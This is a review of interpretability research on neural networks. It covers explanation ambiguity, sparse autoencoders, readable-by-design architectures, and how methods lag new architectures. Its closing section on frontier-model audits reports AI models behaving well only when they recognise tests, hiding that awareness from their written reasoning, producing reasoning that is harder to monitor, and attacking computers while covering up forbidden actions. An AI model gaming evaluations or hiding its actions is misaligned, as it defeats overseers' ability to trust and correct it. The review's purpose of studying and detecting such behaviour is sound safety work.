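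Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can handle strings of nested brackets at any length with *uniform* attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. The contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel, so in "( ) [" only "[" remains. If several brackets are still open, the MLP can find the latest because the first layer has marked each one with its depth. The nesting therefore can't be read from such a model's attention pattern.

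Ordinary training also leads to varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. The average difference between their attention patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. Restricting the first layer to supplying only each bracket's type and depth made the patterns much more alike, reducing the average difference to 0.24.

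Looking at a single weight matrix is no safer. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can compute quite different functions and still have an identical matrix at any chosen place, though the proof doesn't show that training tends to produce such pairs. Neither result rules out explanations that consider the whole network. The cancellation rule is one such explanation, and it proved useful, since models trained to follow it more closely did better on strings about 16 times longer than those in their training data.

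### How reliable sparse autoencoders are

Many researchers hope that sparse autoencoders will reveal the features a model really uses. If they did, retraining an autoencoder from different random weights should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its weights for both detecting and rebuilding activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

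Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore probably misses many meaningful features.

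Older autoencoder designs, which penalise the total activation of the features, were more stable than newer ones that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders of the older type.

Autoencoders that disagree about single features may still agree about groups of them, as the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) instead compares what features do, testing whether removing matched features has the same effect on the output of DINOv2, a vision model. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, but whether it keeps rising toward the output is an open question.

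Interpretability scores don't settle whether the features are reliable either. To calculate these scores, a language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for larger models. They fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which removed even the token's identity.

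A random network can score well because a feature that responds to one token is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features become more abstract. In random ones it stayed low. So the autoencoders did find something that came from training, but the usual scores didn't detect it. Anyone who trains autoencoders on a new architecture needs a random copy of that architecture for comparison.

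### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Different explanations can both be true. "It computes the distance between two numbers" and "it adds two one-sided differences" both correctly describe the six-weight network, at different levels of detail. Differences in detail don't account for the results in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level fixed and still found thousands of explanations. They do question whether a single explanation is always necessary. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

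A more practical reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful, say for predicting or controlling a model, and that researchers can measure usefulness directly. The bracket models that improved on longer strings are a good example. But these tests also need controls, such as the random directions that Syed compared with directions carried over from another model.

Redundancy makes explanations ambiguous in many systems besides neural networks. If a plane can fly on either of its two engines, there is no single answer to which one is keeping it in the air. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains, but unlike researchers who study neural networks, they can't set each cell to a chosen value, rerun the same moment a thousand times, or build a random brain of the same design for comparison. So finding more than one explanation that fits a neural network doesn't show that it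 is opaque in principle.

It does help explain why full access to a network isn't enough to understand it. A decision tree for XOR visibly tests one input and then the other. Each test already has a meaning, so nobody needs to choose among 536 readings. A network's hidden units have no given meaning, and their activations may fit several. Søgaard concluded that unnamed intermediate quantities don't make a small model opaque, and the six-weight network supports this. But the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues has only six hidden units, and experts who had examined all its circuits still could not say which explanation was right. That makes it a candidate for the small opaque model that Søgaard could not find in the literature.

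## Networks designed to be readable

Training gave the hidden units of Méloux's XOR network no fixed meaning. To avoid this, some designers restrict a network before training, so that each part has a meaning from the start or connects to only a few others. If people can read the resulting network directly, neural networks aren't inherently opaque. The six-weight network already proves this on a tiny scale, but it isn't yet known how large and capable a readable network can be.

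### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design, not black boxes with explanations attached. The argument depends on the loss of accuracy being small. On many datasets, many different models predict about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read, and choosing it sacrifices almost no accuracy. Rudin adds that a readable model can even become more accurate, because analysts who can see its mistakes can correct the data and train it again.

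Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The hospital wanted to treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a set of readable rules learned from the same records included one for sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

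The pattern in the data was real. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, concluded that the neural networks must also have learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but nobody could see this by inspecting the networks.

A higher test score doesn't rule out this kind of error. Asthma patients did well in the hospital's own records, so a model that predicts they will do well scores higher. Readability was not enough by itself either. The doctors recognised the rule as dangerous because they already knew about asthma, and they might have missed a false rule about a less familiar condition.

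Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. Nautilus describes a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows deep networks as the most accurate models and the hardest to understand, with decision trees at the other extreme. Rudin reproduces a similar chart and labels it fictional. Some users accept lower accuracy for a model they can read. Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company a choice between a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

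The main reply to Rudin is that most of the evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of past crimes. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts this limit for simple models but distrusts post hoc explanations of image models, telling Nautilus that such interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". If both points are right, people most need readable networks for images, which are also the hardest case to build them for.

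### One curve per input

A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

As with other additive models, a reader can plot each part as a curve and see, for instance, how risk changes with age. A model with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 curves, too many to keep in mind, but each curve is as easy to read as in a smaller model.

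The drawback of an additive model is that its inputs can't interact, so it can't reproduce even the six-weight network. Its outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) must have the same total as its outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), because both pairs use the same four points on the curves. The six-weight network's totals for these pairs are 0 and 2.

In return, some explanations take much less computation. In an ordinary network, finding a minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, can take exponentially many checks by a verification program. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for neural additive models in which, after a preparatory step, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

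The preparatory step calculates how far each input's contribution could fall if the input varied within a set distance of its present value. Suppose a model approves loan applicants who score at least 0, one applicant scores 5, and the contributions of four inputs could fall by 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all four vary, the score could fall by 10 and the decision could change. Fixing the first input removes the largest possible fall but still leaves 6, so no single input can guarantee approval. Fixing the first two leaves 3, so those two together guarantee it.

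This works because the falls add up. An algorithm can sort the inputs by their possible falls and find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the list, as in the search for quasi-minimal circuits. In an ordinary network, the effect of freeing one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists.

Finding the exact lowest point of a curve can still be hard, as the complexity results for additive models showed. Bassan and colleagues avoid some of this work by narrowing down each lowest point only until the ranking is clear. The small networks are also independent, so a computer can analyse them in parallel. In experiments, the method found smaller explanations than existing methods and ran faster, even though those methods looked only for sets from which no input could be dropped.

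Such guarantees are useful because plots can mislead in more ways than by missing a narrow spike. In an example with credit data, someone looking at the curves might conclude that one input alone ensured a positive decision, although small changes to either of two others could reverse it. However, the guarantee covers only inputs within the chosen distance.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Barez and colleagues list among the designs meant to be interpretable, also consist of curves, but they allow inputs to interact. Each connection has a learned curve instead of a weight, and each unit only adds up what it receives. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that two layers of curves are enough for any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region:

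f(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q₁(x₁) + … + φ_qₙ(xₙ) )

The outer sum has 2n + 1 terms, and every φ and Φ is a curve that depends on a single number. Simple functions need fewer terms. The distance between two numbers needs only one, with x₁ and −x₂ as the inner curves and the absolute value as the outer one. Multiplication needs two:

x₁ · x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A reader who recognised the outer curves as parabolas could recover the formula for multiplication from the plots.

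The theorem doesn't guarantee readable curves, and some of the curves it relies on are extremely jagged. Practical networks use smooth curves and may add more layers to compensate. A curve in a later layer then acts on a sum of earlier curves, which may not correspond to any named quantity. The number of curves also grows fast, since connecting 100 units to another 100 takes 10,000 curves. This design therefore seems best suited to functions with a short formula, and a large network of this kind could be as opaque as any other.

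### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then uses only those concepts to predict the answer. A bird classifier might compute

gull score = 2 · (webbed feet) + 1 · (white body) − 3 · (red breast)

With concept values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 2, 1 and −3, the score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3. A user who can see that the bird has a red breast can change the last value to 1, which lowers the score to −0.4. The design makes only this last step readable, because the network that turns the photograph into concept values can be as complicated as any other.

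The bottleneck needs training examples with labelled concepts, and it loses any information those concepts don't cover. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason such models are often less accurate. Some variants add an unlabelled side channel for the missing information and train it not to duplicate the concepts. This recovers some accuracy, but the prediction then depends partly on unlabelled information.

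Unnamed information can also leak through the named concepts. Suppose the classifier gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.90 for gulls and 0.96 for ducks. Both values mean "yes" to a reader, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop this, though accuracy would fall if the model relied on the difference.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model of this type, Steerling-8B, which is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model for which any generated token can be traced to the input, to concepts a person can understand, and to the training data. Tracing a token to the training data finds passages that resemble the output, but those passages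 didn't necessarily cause it.

An automatic system first labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. In the finished model, a transformer produces a vector h for each token, and a concept module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The model's final step is linear, so each concept's contribution to a token's logit can be calculated exactly.

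However, ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original vector, and the module doesn't limit what h can contain. Instead, training discourages the model from relying on ε by randomly leaving it out. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε entirely, but the model lost so much capability that they kept ε.

By Madsen and colleagues' measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the output, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. Suppose the named concepts contribute 2 to a logit, the unlabelled ones 5 and the remainder 1. Concepts then account for 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named ones account for only a quarter. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the whole model is understandable. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters, and the transformer that produces h contains most of the rest.

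They also discuss leakage, such as when a "sports" concept also encodes gender. The model's score for "sports" would still correctly predict what happens when someone changes that concept, but the name wouldn't fully describe what the concept encodes. To limit leakage, they often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. None of their four measures of interpretability tests how much leakage remains.

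All four measures improved as the models and their training data grew. For one measure, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5. But overlap between the named and unlabelled parts rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, a problem that had not appeared in small trials.

Near the end of that run, Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concepts could control the model's text. Adding a concept's direction scored 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the concept's presence with fluency, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Some of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them. The team blamed the lack of practice with steering during training and later added a dedicated phase for it.

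### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, without choosing any concepts in advance. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

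The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, a model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it had to remember whether a variable was a set or a string, or decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. For each task, the team removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error.

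The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value.

The bracket circuit measures the depth of a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. With two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is 0.05, which may be too low to count as nested. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the sparse circuit may have revealed something about ordinary transformers too.

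Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Making a model wider improves the tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model. As a partial alternative, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with linear maps between the two, and used a unit in the sparse model to change the dense model's choice of quotation mark.

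### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit can still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. Drori then used the same pruning method to look for a circuit that, given "when", a name and an action, predicts "when" if the name is a woman's and "is" if it is a man's. The model would not be expected to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

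Pruning could also find the wrong circuit for a task the full model could do. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many pruned circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time.

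Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Gao's team held removed units at their average values, whereas Drori switched them off completely and suspects that the original choice may be more faithful. It also gave larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the model's error is 2.00 normally, 2.10 without the weight and 2.02 after this partial restoration, the rule has recovered 80% of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect and work reliably on new text,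 and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, and this evidence doesn't depend on the pruning method. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

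Another option is to keep all the weights but let only a few units be active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 MLP units in each layer could be active for any token. A language model's descriptions of the units predicted their activity correctly 86.6% of the time. For a dense model with the same prediction error, the figure was 60.5%, and guessing would give 50%. A dense model with the same number of units reached 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from limiting activity rather than adding units.

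Heap and colleagues found that random networks can also do well on tests of this kind, so the circuits are useful additional evidence. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction. The median circuit size was 12 units. Korznikov and colleagues tested these circuits by switching off all other units, so some of Drori's concerns may apply here too.

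They also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense unit mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. The dense layer would seem opaque to someone who looked at it alone, even though it did roughly the same job as the sparse one.

### The accuracy cost on images and language

The results for images are mixed. Enouen and Liu found that an additive model fell far short of a black box on bird photographs, which is unsurprising because it has to treat parts of a picture independently. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. These networks can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but a person still has to judge how two parts are alike.

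Steerling is the largest language-model test covered here. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance because those models also differ in their data and training.

Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that it has a small effect on how performance improves with computation, and that any penalty doesn't grow with scale. Models with the module improved slightly faster, but this was partly because the smallest ones started at a disadvantage, with the module making up about 89% of the model at 10 million parameters. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow, though they don't directly measure it at 8 billion parameters.

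The module needs few extra resources, partly because it leaves the transformer unchanged. Designs that make the transformer itself easier to read need more. The network with few active units needed eight times as many MLP units to match a dense model, although reducing the active units further, from 64 to 8, required only about 2.3 times the width. The weight-sparse models of Gao's team needed at least 100 times the computation.

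Rudin's claim that readable models sacrifice little accuracy is much better supported for tabular data than for language. A hospital that predicts risk from a few dozen measurements can try an additive model and compare its accuracy with a black box's in an afternoon. No capable language model is yet available whose whole computation is readable.

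## How quickly explanation follows a new architecture

Explaining a capable language model requires post hoc methods, which must be adapted whenever developers change the architecture. For Mamba, researchers began adapting them within about three months. A method that runs on a new architecture still has to be validated, so it helps to time its arrival and its validation separately.

### From the first method to the first check

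The table gives four dates for each architecture. An independent check is either a test by people other than a method's inventors or a second team's discovery of the same mechanism. Older studies may exist, so the dates in the last three columns are the latest possible ones. A dash means the date is uncertain, not that nobody has done the work.

| Architecture | Appeared | Adapted method | Causal or circuit study | Independent check |
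|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2014 (pictures of what filters detect) | 2020 (image circuits) | 2018 (randomised weights) |
| Gated recurrent | 1997 (LSTM) | 2015 (inspection of single units) | 2017 (extracted automata) | 2022 (comparison of six methods) |
| Graph | 2016 (graph convolutional network) | 2020 (relevant walks) | – | – |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2019 (attention maps) | 2021 (copying mechanisms) | 2023 (misleading attention patterns) |
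| State-space | December 2023 (Mamba) | March 2024 (hidden attention) | April 2024 (tracing of facts) | October 2024 (one-token offset) |
| Hybrid | 2023 (StripedHyena) | 2026 (patching of layer groups) | 2026 (dictionary lookup) | – |
| Diffusion language model | 2025 (LLaDA) | 2026 (sparse autoencoders) | 2026 (steering while denoising) | – |

The dates for Mamba refer to the first public drafts. Paulo and colleagues posted their study of probes, lenses and steering in April 2024, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed with MambaLRP in June. Some starting dates are debatable. Convolutional networks existed decades before AlexNet made them popular, and LLaDA was not the first diffusion model for text. The gap for hybrids is especially uncertain because, before the 2026 work, researchers had already studied which layers in hybrid models retrieve information.

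Even in the early 1990s, a first explanation could quickly follow a new architecture. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman introduced a simple recurrent network in 1990 and a year later analysed how its hidden state changed as it read a sentence. By contrast, LSTMs had existed for 18 years before researchers reported single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line lengths. The delay may depend more on how many people use an architecture than on the architecture itself.

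Checks have usually taken longer. The randomisation tests came four years after the first pictures of AlexNet's filters, and the bracket experiments came four years after the first attention maps for transformers. The check for Mamba came after only seven months, but it was narrow. A second team found that another Mamba model also stores information one token late, which supports a finding about Mamba's circuits but doesn't test MambaLRP or any other attribution method.

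Researchers also don't always apply newer methods to older architectures. Circuit research began with convolutional networks, yet Barez and colleagues find few large-scale studies of feature extraction or circuits in modern convolutional networks.

### Model size and difficulty of the behaviour

A method that works on a small model answering a simple question may fail on a large model doing a harder task. The next table gives examples of causal tests on newer architectures.

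| Architecture | Size of model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2.8 billion parameters | Answering multiple-choice questions |
| RWKV | 7 billion | Answering multiple-choice questions, or writing a story in French |
| Hybrid | 35 billion | Looking up one word in a dictionary of eight pairs |
| Diffusion language model | 8 billion | Including a chosen concept in a text |

None of these tests involves a model that works towards a goal over many steps, and such behaviour is difficult to explain even in transformers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). They also named self-repair as an obstacle, the kind of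 compensation by later layers that Zeng's team found in Qwen3.5.

Incomplete coverage is another problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

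Some basic questions about recurrent models are still open. In November 2026, almost three years after Mamba appeared, Barez and colleagues included among them how these models store and update information in their state, and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next. Researchers have partial answers for particular tasks, such as Mamba's one-token offset, but no general account.

### What shortens the wait

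Researchers could explain Mamba quickly partly because it shares so much with earlier networks. Paulo and colleagues note that the inventors of the tuned lens took part of the idea from earlier work that used probes to read predictions from the intermediate layers of ResNet image classifiers. The idea passed from convolutional networks to transformers and then to Mamba. For MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took a normalisation rule from work on transformers and the γ-rule from work on image networks, so they needed new rules for only three components. They expect those rules to be useful for other models with similar parts, such as multiplicative gates.

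Shared software and open weights also helped. Paulo and colleagues chose Mamba and RWKV because anyone could download strong trained versions, and they ran lightly modified code that others had written for transformers. Without the published weights, they would have had to train the models themselves or wait for the developers to run the tests.

AI systems may further shorten the time it takes to explain a new architecture. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes giving Claude public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without human direction. It found improvements in all ten categories without making the models less capable.

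Those were changes to training, not explanations, but adapting an explanation method can involve a similar loop. For relevance propagation, an AI system could write a rule for a new operation, check whether the relevance still adds up, and revise the rule if it doesn't. Checking whether the resulting explanation is true would be harder to automate. A rule can conserve relevance and still assign it to the wrong inputs, and the usual scores for sparse autoencoders can be as high on random networks as on trained ones. Automation will therefore probably speed up producing methods more than validating them, unless researchers also develop better tests.

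### What lengthens it

New operations cause delays because an existing explanation method can still run on them but give faulty results. This happened when the transformer rules for relevance propagation were applied to Mamba, and researchers had to notice the fault and work out which components caused it.

An architecture may also change while people are studying it. RWKV's state was a vector in version 4 and became a set of matrices in version 5. Paulo and colleagues tested the lenses on version 4 and steering on version 5, so their results don't show that all these tools work on either version. A model that combines two families can also easily fall outside studies of both. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena, the hybrid in the table, because its attention layers meant it wasn't a recurrent network by their definition.

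Keeping a model closed mainly delays independent checks. Anthropic can run a new method on Claude as soon as its researchers have written the code, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access to the activations. They can test the same method on an open model, which helps show whether the method works in general, but not whether a particular claim about Claude is true.

### Forecasts and research agendas

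In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, in which case interpretability would mature too late.

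The case for optimism rested on fast progress. By April 2025, researchers could to some extent trace a model's steps and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. In one exercise, a team deliberately introduced a problem into a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Reaching the 2027 goal is hard to define because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. A tool that finds eight out of ten planted problems may find a smaller share of those that arise on their own. The model organisms of Szablewski and colleagues showed how much a tool's success rate can depend on the way a habit was trained in.

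Meanwhile, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had become less optimistic about explaining networks completely. They announced that this was no longer their main goal and that they had turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. Those measurements improved, but the team couldn't tell what that implied about how useful the autoencoders were. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had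 thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes between people it has learned facts about and people it hasn't.

One objection to this approach is that people often can't foresee the uses of basic science, so demanding results within about ten years could rule out the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues allow some curiosity-driven research, but suggest limiting the initial exploration to about two weeks and then testing the insights on a concrete task. They claim that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more with the pragmatic approach, not that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

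Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused on a complete account of how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable as a guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

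Neither change of priorities shows that Amodei's goal is unachievable. A tool could detect most problems without explaining most of the network. But both teams had hoped for a fuller understanding and now put more effort into partial tools. By then, transformers were more than eight years old and interpretability researchers had studied them more than any other architecture, so their history gives little support to the idea that explanation matures quickly.

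In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit interpretability research with real progress in finding features and circuits and in changing models' behaviour. But they find that current methods, most of them developed on transformers, leave many behaviours partly unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested, and ask whether people could do the same safety work equally well without interpretability. They recommend combining interpretability with other safeguards.

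### Use on frontier models

The best evidence that interpretability can already help with safety comes from Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this *evaluation awareness*, the rate rose to about 8%.

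Nanda and colleagues cite this case in support of their approach because the researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it. But the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't necessarily how often it would misbehave if it never suspected a test. Nanda and colleagues also warn that it is hard to tell whether such a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness or a side effect of the steering.

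In a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in a short text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must have carried. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it in its answers or written reasoning.

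Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. If the first copy wrote "the user is a nurse" whenever the prompt was about cooking, the second could learn to reconstruct cooking activations accurately from that sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so they checked the audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, which lets outsiders test the method even though they can't repeat the audit.

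In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a similar audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

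These figures come from a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The omission makes the audit hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 transcripts and shows evaluation awareness in 430. If the awareness never prevented misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be 1%. If it prevented misbehaviour in 43 of those 430, the rate would be 5.3%. A score of 6 or more suggests that the awareness affected some choice, but not that the model would otherwise have done something harmful. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 came closer to showing what the model would otherwise have done because it changed the model's internal state and measured what happened.

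Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate past misbehaviour. Lindsey mentions AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Amodei hoped to detect most problems in advance by 2027. Finding the cause of a known incident is easier, because the investigators already know which behaviour to look for.
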